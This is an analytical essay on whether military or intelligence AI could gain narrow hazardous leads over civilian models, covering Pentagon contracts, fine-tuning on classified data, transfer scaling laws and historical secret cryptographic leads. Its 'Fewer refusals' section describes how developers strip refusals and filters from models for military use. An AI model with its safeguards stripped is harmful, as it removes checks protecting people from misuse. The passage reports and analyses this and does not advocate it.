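# Could dangerous AI capabilities appear first in military or intelligence systems?

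## What a narrow military lead would be

Private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and armed forces buy them. These models, which are trained on very large datasets, are usually called frontier models (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run their products on its classified networks, according to *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. The department depends heavily on such companies, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering,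 admitted that relying on a single company's model had been a mistake.

Yet the department has assets that none of its suppliers has. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth listed among America's advantages two decades of data from combat and intelligence operations that "no other military can replicate". Armed forces and intelligence services also have radars, missiles and secret access to other countries' computer networks. A service that trails the companies in general AI might therefore still be the first to develop a specific dangerous capability, but only if it can put these assets to use. Hegseth called the data advantage "meaningless" if developers and operators cannot exploit it. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that officials were still working that autumn to make the data, from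 some 800 sources, accessible.

The Department of War lags behind the public in everyday general-purpose AI. Hegseth wrote in January that it could not go on using models "months or years old", and told his AI office to arrange for new ones to arrive within 30 days of public release. ChatGPT won approval for unclassified military work only on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). In September, an anonymous official told Vincent, of the news site DefenseScoop, that they paid privately for Anthropic's Claude and did in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official said that GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, gave them no way to connect other software to the models, build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) or use AI inside an inbox. The time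 saving is one person's estimate and concerns office work. The account also fits poorly with the department's claim that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the same portal in five months. Staff do use the portal, as Graham reported in September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). Some units also get more from AI than the anonymous official did. An Army captain said that an agent his team built alongside soldiers at Fort Campbell cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The National Security Agency, America's signals-intelligence service, may be a bigger exception. It runs voluntary model testing under an executive order of June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*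 (2026), and could see some models before the public does.

### General, narrow and hazardous capabilities

A general capability is competence across most intellectual work, so that one model can draft a contract, repair a program and work through a proof. A narrow capability is skill at one kind of task, such as finding vehicles in drone video. AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2016, could do nothing else. General models have narrow capabilities too, and can be much better at some tasks than others. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses the phrase "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary ability in a few areas, such as cybersecurity.

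A state has a narrow lead when its system does a specific hazardous task better than any civilian system of the same date. "Narrow" describes the task, and the software that does it can be of any kind. A state with a narrow lead can be well behind on everything else.

A capability is hazardous if using it, losing control of it or having it stolen could kill many people, disable services that a society depends on, or make war more likely. Plenty of military software does things that no civilian product does and endangers nobody. For example, the Army has a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, and it may well be the best system in the world at that task.

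A capability can make war more likely without hurting anyone directly. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the world would then have sensors that naval planners had expected only far beyond their planning horizon. Three NATO countries and Russia keep part of their nuclear forces on submarines because submarines are hard to find, which lets each of them threaten retaliation after a surprise attack. Pruet and colleagues warn that the prospect of an opponent's imminent advantage makes preventive war attractive, so a government that thought its rival was about to be able to locate its submarines would have a reason to act first.

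### Model leads and system leads

In a model lead, the advantage lies in the trained model itself. Suppose that a navy spends years recording the faint magnetic disturbance made by submarines' steel hulls, keeps the recordings secret, and trains a neural network on them to pick the signal out of the noise. (The secret archive is hypothetical, but researchers have long worked on using AI for this kind of filtering.) The network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, now store what it learned. A thief who copied the weights onto a civilian computer and supplied readings from a comparable sensor would gain the same ability to detect submarines.

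A system lead comes from what surrounds the model, such as data feeds, network access, sensors, weapons or legal authority. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting platform, illustrates this because the department changed the model inside it. Maven had used Claude, the same family of models that the anonymous official paid for at home. Anthropic then insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department refused the terms and declared the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other companies' models months earlier. He said that users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

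If Maven remained as useful after that change, most of its advantage over a commercial subscription must come from the intelligence it receives and the forces it connects. Michael had good reason to describe the switch as painless, so his account of user satisfaction may be too favorable. Vincent mentions "military-tuned" models in the department's early deployments, so the military may also have a small lead in the models themselves.

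The same secret data can produce a model lead or a system lead, depending on when the model gets the data. Training a model on intercepted messages changes its weights, so the advantage stays with the model. If the model only searches the intercepts when an analyst asks a question, the advantage disappears once it loses access to them. A programme can do both, which makes it hard to say how much of the result comes from the model itself.

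### Three tests for a claimed lead

Anyone who claims that a military or intelligence service is ahead should be able to say whether its system outperforms the best civilian one, where the advantage comes from, and how fast civilians could match it.

Showing that a state's system outperforms civilian ones requires a fair comparison. It has to be compared with the best civilian system of the same date, since the field moves so fast that beating last year's product shows little. Both systems also have to be tested in the conditions in which the state would use them, because those conditions can reverse their ranking. A frontier model in a data centre will beat a small model on almost any benchmark (a standard set of test problems), but it is no help to a ship whose satellite link an enemy has jammed. Secrecy often rules out a direct comparison, and a claim of superiority then rests on indirect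 evidence and should carry less weight.

A military AI system's advantage may come partly from the records it can read, not only from its model. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom. An organisation lets an AI system read its maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment plans, each of them properly protected. Someone asks which units will probably have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of military weaknesses that none of the documents contained. An ordinary commercial model might be good enough to produce it, but a civilian would not have the records.

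How fast civilians could catch up depends largely on what they are missing. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that ideas in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep them to themselves. He estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only three months behind the best models, and says that frontier capabilities reach consumer-grade hardware within twelve months. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which only nine nations have ever built. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, but states can deny one another enriched uranium and precision manufacturing equipment.

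Dotterrer's three-month figure is for general models, and a secret specialised system might keep its lead for longer or lose it sooner. A lead that rests on a clever training method looks like the physics, while one that rests on a satellite network or twenty years of intercepts looks more like the uranium. Some leads may also last because no civilian tries to close them. A company has no legal authority to break into a foreign ministry's network, and few customers would pay it to jam an air-defence radar. In those cases, the time civilians would need to match the state if they tried is a better measure of the lead than the time they actually take.

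### Where the advantage might lie

Pruet and colleagues think that more general models "may have the greatest potential for transforming the security landscape". They accept that specialised models are already changing warfare, but do not cover applications such as image recognition and the late stages of targeting. They also see the boundary between specialised and general models blurring "as specialized functions yield to more general systems".

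Pruet and colleagues argue that governments will get strategically important capabilities from a civilian effort as large as their own defence research. A state's narrow lead would then be at risk from the next general model that happened to be good at the same task. They cite the marine chronometer, an accurate ship's clock for finding longitude, which came out of commercial navigation and transformed naval warfare, and the telegraph and the steamship, which had military effects on a similar scale. Gains in mathematics, coding and writing have also tended to arrive together in frontier models, and if that continues, whoever reaches one important threshold first will reach many of them first. Private AI investment in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025, while the Pentagon's whole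 research and development budget for 2025 was about $140 billion. Pruet and colleagues do not treat their conclusion as settled, and they take spiky AI seriously as a possibility.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a single-author preprint, Grogan (2026) predicts nearly the opposite, a "permanent divergence" between commercial AI and a classified national-security track. He argues that training ever larger models on public text no longer gives anyone a lasting advantage, because rivals can get the same text and open-weight models have caught up. Data that others cannot get therefore becomes more valuable. Governments have decades of imagery, intercepts, reports from human sources and records of operational planning. They can download an open-weight model, put it on a network with no outside connection, and fine-tune it there (train it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset).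 No vendor takes part or can withdraw the resulting model.

Grogan compares the outcome to the classified networks that the US government runs separately from the public internet. He claims that the commercial track "is not the most capable track" and that the most consequential AI development of the next decade will happen in secret. He also says that these systems do not appear on public benchmarks, so readers can do little to check his claims. His forecast covers leads in whole systems as well as in models, because he regards intelligence as "increasingly a property of the system, not the model".

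Grogan and the OpenAI group, Pruet and colleagues, both expect governments to draw on commercial models. They disagree about what happens after a state specialises one on secret data. Pruet and colleagues expect general systems to take over specialised functions, while Grogan expects the secret data to keep military and commercial development permanently separate.

Defence start-ups and their investors care less about which model is most capable than about which one troops can use in the field. Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran whose firm AIN Ventures invests in such companies, conceded in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that none of them will beat the big frontier models on reasoning benchmarks. But he would choose a model 85% as capable that runs at the front, on a broken or jammed network, over GPT-5 in a data centre that troops cannot reach. OpenAI's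 contract limits the military to using the company's models through the cloud, so troops would lose access to them when the connection fails. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, presented this limit as a safeguard that keeps the models out of weapons and sensors.

Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator whose company, Smack Technologies, has raised $32 million, says that commercial language models cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space that decide which munition must be where, and when. He also says that only people with combat experience can supply the training material. "There is no training set for World War Three," he told reporters. He has a commercial interest in these claims, but if he is right, his product would have a model lead as well as the advantage of working without a cloud connection.

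Dotterrer, at the Modern War Institute, also emphasises fielding, because he argues that ideas spread fast. If everyone soon has the same algorithms, the winner is whoever turns them into working equipment first, and rivals are acquiring the same capability while a model is still in testing. He thinks China's strength is its institutions, which are designed to move civilian technology into military use quickly, and says that its AI is not better by most measures. He makes an exception to the fast spread of ideas for the skill of fitting a general model to a particular military problem. That skill is tacit and belongs to the organisation that learned it, so it does not spread through published papers as an algorithm does.

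## What classified data and specialised training add to a model

An armed force that wants a military version of a commercial model can connect it to classified documents, train it further on specialised material, train it through practice on military tasks, or remove some of its refusals. Connecting it to documents does not change its weights, but the other changes usually do. A product's name does not reliably show which of these changes, if any, the developer made. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, the versions on the GenAI.mil portal, help with unclassified planning, logistics and paperwork, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. These tasks do not require secret training data.

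### How a general model becomes a military one

Retrieval is the least invasive change. Software cuts an agency's documents into short passages and gives each one a string of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts the question into numbers in the same way, picks the passages that match it most closely and adds them to the prompt. The model reads them and answers. The secrets stay in the files, so the software can check what a user may see before it fetches anything. Brian Raymond, the chief executive of Unstructured, one of the firms working on this, says that analysts can retrieve only what their job requires, according to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*

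Retrieval supplies a model with classified documents when someone asks a question, so the model does not need to train on them. But a prompt can hold only a limited number of passages. If the signs of a submarine's patrol pattern are scattered across two million sensor records, no handful of passages will contain the pattern, and the model would have to learn it from all the records.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In continued pre-training, the model tries to predict each next piece of a large body of raw data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A model could learn an agency's jargon this way, along with many of the facts in the agency's files. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply pairs of requests and good answers, such as a sensor report and an experienced analyst's assessment of it. In preference tuning, people compare two answers and the training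 favours the one they chose.

Developers can use any of these methods to change all the weights, or they can freeze the weights and train a small add-on. The best-known way to train an add-on is low-rank adaptation. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, a typical add-on is two thin tables with about 65,000 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. This could suit an intelligence service, which could leave the original model unclassified and train a separate classified add-on for each secret programme. Developers can fine-tune on published field manuals without using any secrets, but with either approach, fine-tuning on secrets makes the result secret too, because the trained numbers carry traces of the material.

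Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person grades each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right answer, so the model can end up better than its teachers. But the method needs a reliable way to grade attempts. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) observes that many tasks have neither a huge ready-made dataset nor a perfect simulator like the one for Go. War has no such simulator. A simulated air battle is only as accurate as its figures for each radar's range and how often each missile misses, and for real equipment those figures are usually classified. A military might therefore need few secret documents for reinforcement learning, but it would need a highly classified simulator. If the simulator's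 figures were wrong, the model would learn tactics that work only in the simulation.

It is hard to tell which of these methods the department's suppliers have used. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, but the government blacked out many of the pages. Under the July 2025 contracts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and these became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

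### Fewer refusals

Commercial developers train their models to decline some requests, and often run separate filters on the questions and answers. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT will not help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A developer can loosen these limits by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies, rewriting its standing instructions, or switching off the filters.

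Relaxing a model's refusals gives the user access to skills the model already had, without adding new ones, and requires no classified data. A military with such a model could be ahead of the public, but hardly ahead of the company that built it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train the refusals out of it. Relaxed refusals therefore matter less for a narrow lead than data or sensors do, though they may matter a good deal for misuse.

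Reports conflict on how far AI companies have loosened their restrictions for the Pentagon. Albergotti (February 2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions in the models themselves, while OpenAI was supplying the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. iTnews, drawing on Reuters, reported in *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks* that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its usual user restrictions. Both could be true if Albergotti was describing the refusals trained into the model and Reuters was describing the rules about what customers may do with it.

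That deal covered unclassified work. Under its later agreement for classified networks, OpenAI says it keeps its safety software running as it thinks best and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. But one of the contract documents The Intercept obtained describes "OpenAI Mission Models", made for national security work, as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, and the department now says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The agreement for classified networks also has a section on Mission Models, but its text is entirely blacked out. By OpenAI's account, the department asked for such a model, but it is unknown whether it got one.

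### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, says that language models could at the time read such data but not be trained on it. Some were already reading it to help analyse targets in Iran. Earlier training contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

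Under the plan, a company would place a copy of its model in a data centre accredited for secret work, where it would be trained. The government would still own the data, and the company's staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. First, the Pentagon wanted to test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

A model trained on classified data might repeat a secret to someone who isn't cleared to know it. Suppose it was trained on reports from a human source inside a foreign ministry. A logistics officer using the same model asks an innocent question about that ministry, and the answer includes a detail that only the source could have supplied. Retrieval software could have withheld the report, but a trained model has no separate file to withhold because the information is spread across many weights. The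 agency can restrict the model to people cleared for everything in it, which leaves few users, or keep the most sensitive material out of the training, which gives up part of the benefit.

These worries already support an industry. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage sells an AI platform to the department, told Fortune (2026) that the market for helping government use AI securely was probably worth $2 billion, though he has a commercial interest in a high estimate. The News International reported that Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the problem a Catch-22 because too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the AI less effective.

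No official or company seems to have publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, describes the May 2026 agreements as deals to deploy models on classified networks, which is different from training them there. Vincent's September report that about 90% of the classified work had already moved away from Anthropic also concerns which models people use. The blacked-out section on Mission Models is headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement". Refinement could well mean fine-tuning, but the heading doesn't specify the data. The lack of public confirmation is also weak evidence that training hasn't begun, because an agency that took the open-weight route Grogan describes would need no supplier and would have good reason to keep quiet.

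### How much extra data is worth

If the training does go ahead, how much better would the models get? The best-known attempt to put a number on this sort of gain comes from Hernandez and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI. They trained some transformers (the neural-network design behind today's chatbots) on nothing but code in the programming language Python. They trained others on ordinary text first and then fine-tuned them on Python. They varied the size of the model and the amount of Python, and measured how well each model predicted Python that it had not seen before. When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

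D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the size of the fine-tuning dataset, in characters. N is the number of parameters in the model, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word positions. D_T is the "effective data transferred", which is the additional Python, in characters, that a model of the same size trained only on Python would have needed to do equally well. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the experiments. For transfer from text to Python, k is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

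For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, some 470 times the amount of Python used. Training on ordinary text therefore helped the model greatly with a programming language. Hernandez and colleagues estimate roughly 1,000 times from the measured curve, so the formula is accurate to within a factor of about two in this case.

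Giving the model ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by 10^0.18, or about 1.5. Making the model ten times larger with the same amount of Python multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Matching that gain with data alone would take roughly a hundred times as much Python. If military data behaved like Python, a service that fine-tuned a small or outdated model would need an enormous archive to make up for not using the best model available.

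Two other results from the same experiments make secret data look more valuable. First, close substitutes were surprisingly poor. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the ordinary text with code in other programming languages, the benefit before any fine-tuning rose only about tenfold, which they considered modest. They concluded that training on the target data itself is much better where possible. Second, the model also learns directly from the fine-tuning data, and D_T grows so slowly that D_F eventually overtakes it. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the formula puts that point near 27 billion characters. This stretches the formula far beyond the models tested, and perhaps beyond the small datasets for which it holds, but a service with decades of intercepted communications could plausibly have that much text. Beyond that point, most of the value would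 come from the archive itself.

When the specialised dataset is very large, training a model on general text first can make it perform worse. Small models trained on text and then on Python never matched models trained only on Python, even with ten or a hundred times the data that should have been enough. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification". They did not tune the training to avoid it, and it may not affect larger models.

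### Why radar and imagery may differ

Applying these exponents to radar signals would be unwise. Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and say that other pairs of data might not follow a power law. Python code also contains English in its comments and function names, whereas a radar signal is a long series of measurements of radio energy. A model trained on internet text may start with almost no advantage on radar data, and training a small network from scratch might work better.

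Imagery is probably somewhere in between. A model learns about edges, shadows and vehicles from photographs on the internet, and some of that carries over to aerial images. Less will carry over to infrared video or radar images, where a truck looks very different than it does in a photograph.

Hernandez and colleagues scored their models on predicting the next piece of a file, and did not test supervised learning or reinforcement learning. A targeting officer wants to know how often the system misses a launcher or mistakes a tractor for one, and steady gains in prediction need not steadily reduce those errors.

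*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) offers a formula that fits the military question better. It relates the model's error after fine-tuning, L, to the amount of general training data, p, and the amount of fine-tuning data, f:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

(α and β stand for different constants here.) E is the error that no amount of training could remove, A scales the benefit of general training, and G is the "transfer gap". With unlimited general data, the first term in the brackets disappears but G remains, so only more fine-tuning data can reduce the error further. A company that keeps adding public data will nearly catch up with an agency that has secret data if G is small, but never will if G is large. The paper tested this on a single language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and says that other formulas might fit better. Nobody seems to have published a value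 of G for radar pulses or drone video.

### Civilian precedents

Finance provided an early test of whether specialised data could make up for a general model's greater scale. In March 2023 the financial-information company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. Its developers trained it from scratch on more than 700 billion tokens (fragments of words), split roughly equally between financial and general text. It beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's results with Bloomberg's published scores. On a test that requires arithmetic over company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of people and organisations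 in financial documents.

The comparison was not entirely fair, since GPT-4 got different prompts and was probably a much larger model. Most of Bloomberg's financial text also came from the web, so the comparison is better evidence about specialised data than about secret data. Still, the result matches what the Python experiments would suggest for material that resembles ordinary prose.

The advantage gained from specialised training can be short-lived. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reported preparing a version of its o1 model for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with extra reinforcement learning on coding and a hand-written strategy for choosing which answers to submit. This version scored 213 points under the contest's normal limit on submissions. Within months, o3, a newer general model without any such strategy,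 scored 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal.

Specialisation looks more useful in medicine. Google fine-tuned its open Gemma 3 model on medical text and images to make MedGemma. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), this improved the classification of chest X-rays by 15.5 to 18.1% over the original model, and answers to medical questions about images by 2.6 to 10%. The gain was larger on X-rays, as one would expect if specialised data matters most where the internet has the least relevant data. But Google compared models of about the same size, so the result does not show that MedGemma would beat the best general model of its day.

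Almost no military comparisons from 2026 are public. Michael's remarks about ChatGPT, Claude and Grok compared different companies' models, and the department does not appear to have published any test comparing a military-tuned model with its original version.

### What limits classified data

Classified archives are less useful for training than their size suggests. Analysts gathered most of the material to answer immediate questions, and much of it lacks labels, the correct answers that supervised training needs. A model can learn little about vehicles from drone footage until someone marks the vehicles, as people did by hand for Project Maven. In some cases, nobody knows the correct label. An analyst who decided in 2011 that a truck was carrying a missile may never have learned whether it was, and a model trained on such judgements will copy the analyst's mistakes as well as the skill.

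Security markings are also unreliable. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap "vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In an August notice, the Air Force had blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent overclassification, and mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg's remedy is an AI pilot, which Lawrence (2026) also reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. It should produce a limited tool within 180 days. Until then, anyone assembling a training set has to rely on markings that Feinberg considers faulty.

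Even correctly marked data is hard to combine, because secret programmes keep their data in separate compartments and clear people for each one individually. Only someone cleared for all ten compartments should use a model trained on ten, but training a separate model on each leaves every model with a tenth of the data. If the Python exponent applied, a tenth of the data would still give about two-thirds of the effective transferred data. The formula does not account for the connections lost between compartments, such as those between a ship in one and its radar in another, and those connections may be the main reason for training on the whole archive.

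Qualified people are also scarce. Most engineers who know how to train a frontier model work for companies, and few hold the necessary clearances. Much of the work consists of looking at examples the model gets wrong and finding out why, but under the Pentagon's plan, company staff would rarely be allowed to see those examples.

### When specialised data should win

Classified data should help a model most when it has no public equivalent and includes a record of what happened. A large archive of an adversary's radar signals, matched to the radars that sent them and to the jamming that worked, would meet both conditions. Diplomatic reporting doesn't meet either very well, because it is prose, which general models already handle, and its accuracy often stays in doubt for years. For such reporting, a strong commercial model with retrieval may do as well as a fine-tuned one, and the agency can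 switch to a better model whenever one comes out.

An agency that fine-tunes a model on classified data cannot simply transfer the new weights to the next base model. It has to repeat the training in its accredited data centre each time, or a general model will overtake its specialised one, as o3 overtook the contest version of o1. The classified data stays useful much longer than any model trained on it, so a lead based on that data will last only if the agency can retrain about as quickly as companies release new models.

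The Pentagon's planned first trial will not show whether classified data creates such a lead, because it uses commercial satellite images, which companies can also buy. A good result would demonstrate that fine-tuning works on imagery, and a civilian laboratory could repeat it. A better test would fine-tune one copy of the best general model on all the data that can be bought and another copy on the same data plus the secret archive, then score both on events in neither training set.

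## Earlier secret technical leads and how long they lasted

The best-documented cases of a state knowing something technical before the public come from cryptography. The secret papers are dated, so historians can compare them with the published ones. These leads were in mathematical methods rather than trained models, and not all of the methods were hazardous, but they still show how long a state can keep an idea to itself and how outsiders catch up.

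### GCHQ and public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces struggled to manage the vast quantities of keys they needed. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, that everyone thought sharing a key was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to mask the speaker's voice, then subtract it. Only the receiver had to know the noise, so the two callers did not have to agree on anything beforehand. In January 1970 Ellis proved in a classified paper that ordinary encryption could also work without a shared key, if the recipient took part in it. But his proof used lookup tables far too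 large to build.

Clifford Cocks worked out the basis of a practical method in one evening in 1973, within six weeks of joining the agency, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) uses this difference in a short recipe for encrypting messages. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 5 and announces only their product, 15. A sender whose message is the number 7 raises 7 to the 15th power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves 2, then divides 13 by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves those two remainders is 7. With primes hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees the product has no known practical way to find the primes on an ordinary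 computer.

This is essentially the RSA algorithm, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described in an MIT memo of 4 April 1977. GCHQ was therefore more than three years ahead on the method and more than six years ahead on the general idea, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented in June 1976.

GCHQ's lead is less certain for what is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two people each send one number over an open line and both calculate the same secret key. Malcolm Williamson (1974) described a clumsier scheme that needed three transmissions in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. He wrote up the simple version only on 10 August 1976, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier. Bomgardner, of the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History, relates in *Non-Secret Encryption* that Diffie and Hellman wrote their paper that same month.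 They published it in November.

GCHQ had reason to want the credit, and for years outsiders had only retyped copies of its papers. But a contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange reports that the agency later briefly published scans of Ellis's 1970 paper and Cocks's 1973 paper that closely match the retyped versions. Bomgardner also cites an internal NSA memo of 15 October 1976 that discusses Williamson's 1974 paper and concludes that the secret was out. Diffie accepts that GCHQ made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

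GCHQ did not disclose the work until December 1997, so it kept the secret for two decades after losing the lead. It gained little from being first. Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency had considered using his method and correctly decided that it needed too much computing power for the computers of the time. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the agencies had the mathematics but "never understood its significance". That seems unfair to Ellis, who was trying to solve the key-sharing problem that these methods now solve on the internet, but Cocks admits that he did not foresee where technology would go.

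### IBM, the NSA and differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known since at least 1974 about a powerful attack that had not been openly published.

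DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits. In each of 16 rounds, it mixes part of the block with part of a secret key and looks up the result in eight fixed tables called S-boxes. Differential cryptanalysis traces the difference between two messages through these rounds. Tracing a single message soon fails because the unknown key affects every lookup, but two messages are mixed with the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The S-boxes also turn some differences into particular other differences unusually often. In one S-box, 8 of the 32 possible input pairs with a certain difference produce the same output difference, when an even spread would give 2. An attacker who can get enough chosen messages encrypted can follow such biases through the rounds and work out the key.

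IBM's team chose DES's S-boxes to weaken these biases. Academics rediscovered the attack in stages. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Shamir and Eli Biham soon followed. The secret lead lasted about 16 years. Biham and Shamir's attack on the full version of DES required some 160 trillion chosen messages, which made it impractical.

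The S-boxes also support Coppersmith's recollection. They had been public since the 1970s, and they resist the attack far better than randomly chosen ones would, according to an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* records that Coppersmith told them about the 1974 work shortly before the book went to press.

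It is less clear how much of the lead belonged to the state. The SolarSPELL article cites the journalist Steven Levy, who says that IBM's researchers discovered the attack themselves and that the NSA asked them to keep it secret. Coppersmith writes that, after discussions with the NSA, the team withheld its design criteria because publishing them would have revealed the technique and weakened America's advantage over other countries. He does not say when the NSA learned of the technique. So a company may have made the discovery and then kept it secret for the government's sake. The secrecy also led many people to suspect that DES contained a trapdoor.

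### Flame and the forged Microsoft signature

In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. It spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. According to Fillinger and Stevens in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, malware analysts were almost certain that a state had built it, and the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, called it a joint American and Israeli effort. No government has confirmed this.

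A digital signature usually covers a short fingerprint of a file, calculated with a hash function. If two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In a chosen-prefix collision, an attacker takes two different files and adds calculated data to each so that their fingerprints match. Flame's makers did this with an old hash function called MD5. They got a Microsoft licensing service to sign a harmless-looking certificate, then used the signature on a malicious certificate with the same fingerprint.

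Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, helped publish the first chosen-prefix attack on MD5 in 2007. In *Counter-Cryptanalysis*, Stevens (2013) showed that such attacks leave traces that a program can detect from just one of the two colliding files. He ran his program on Flame's certificate, expecting to see his own method, and found a variant that nobody had published. He said in a 2012 statement from CWI that the variant "required world-class cryptanalysis".

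A fuller reconstruction made the variant look less impressive. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that it took about 2^49.3 basic MD5 operations, or roughly 40,000 hours on a single processor core. The best published attack took about 2^44.55, so Flame's needed about 27 times as much computation. They found "no indications at all of superior techniques", though the variant may have been more efficient in practice on graphics chips. Flame's makers could have been hiding better methods, but Fillinger and Stevens see little reason why they would. At the time, nobody had publicly shown how to detect these attacks, and anyone worried about revealing secret knowledge could have used the free toolkit available since mid-2009.

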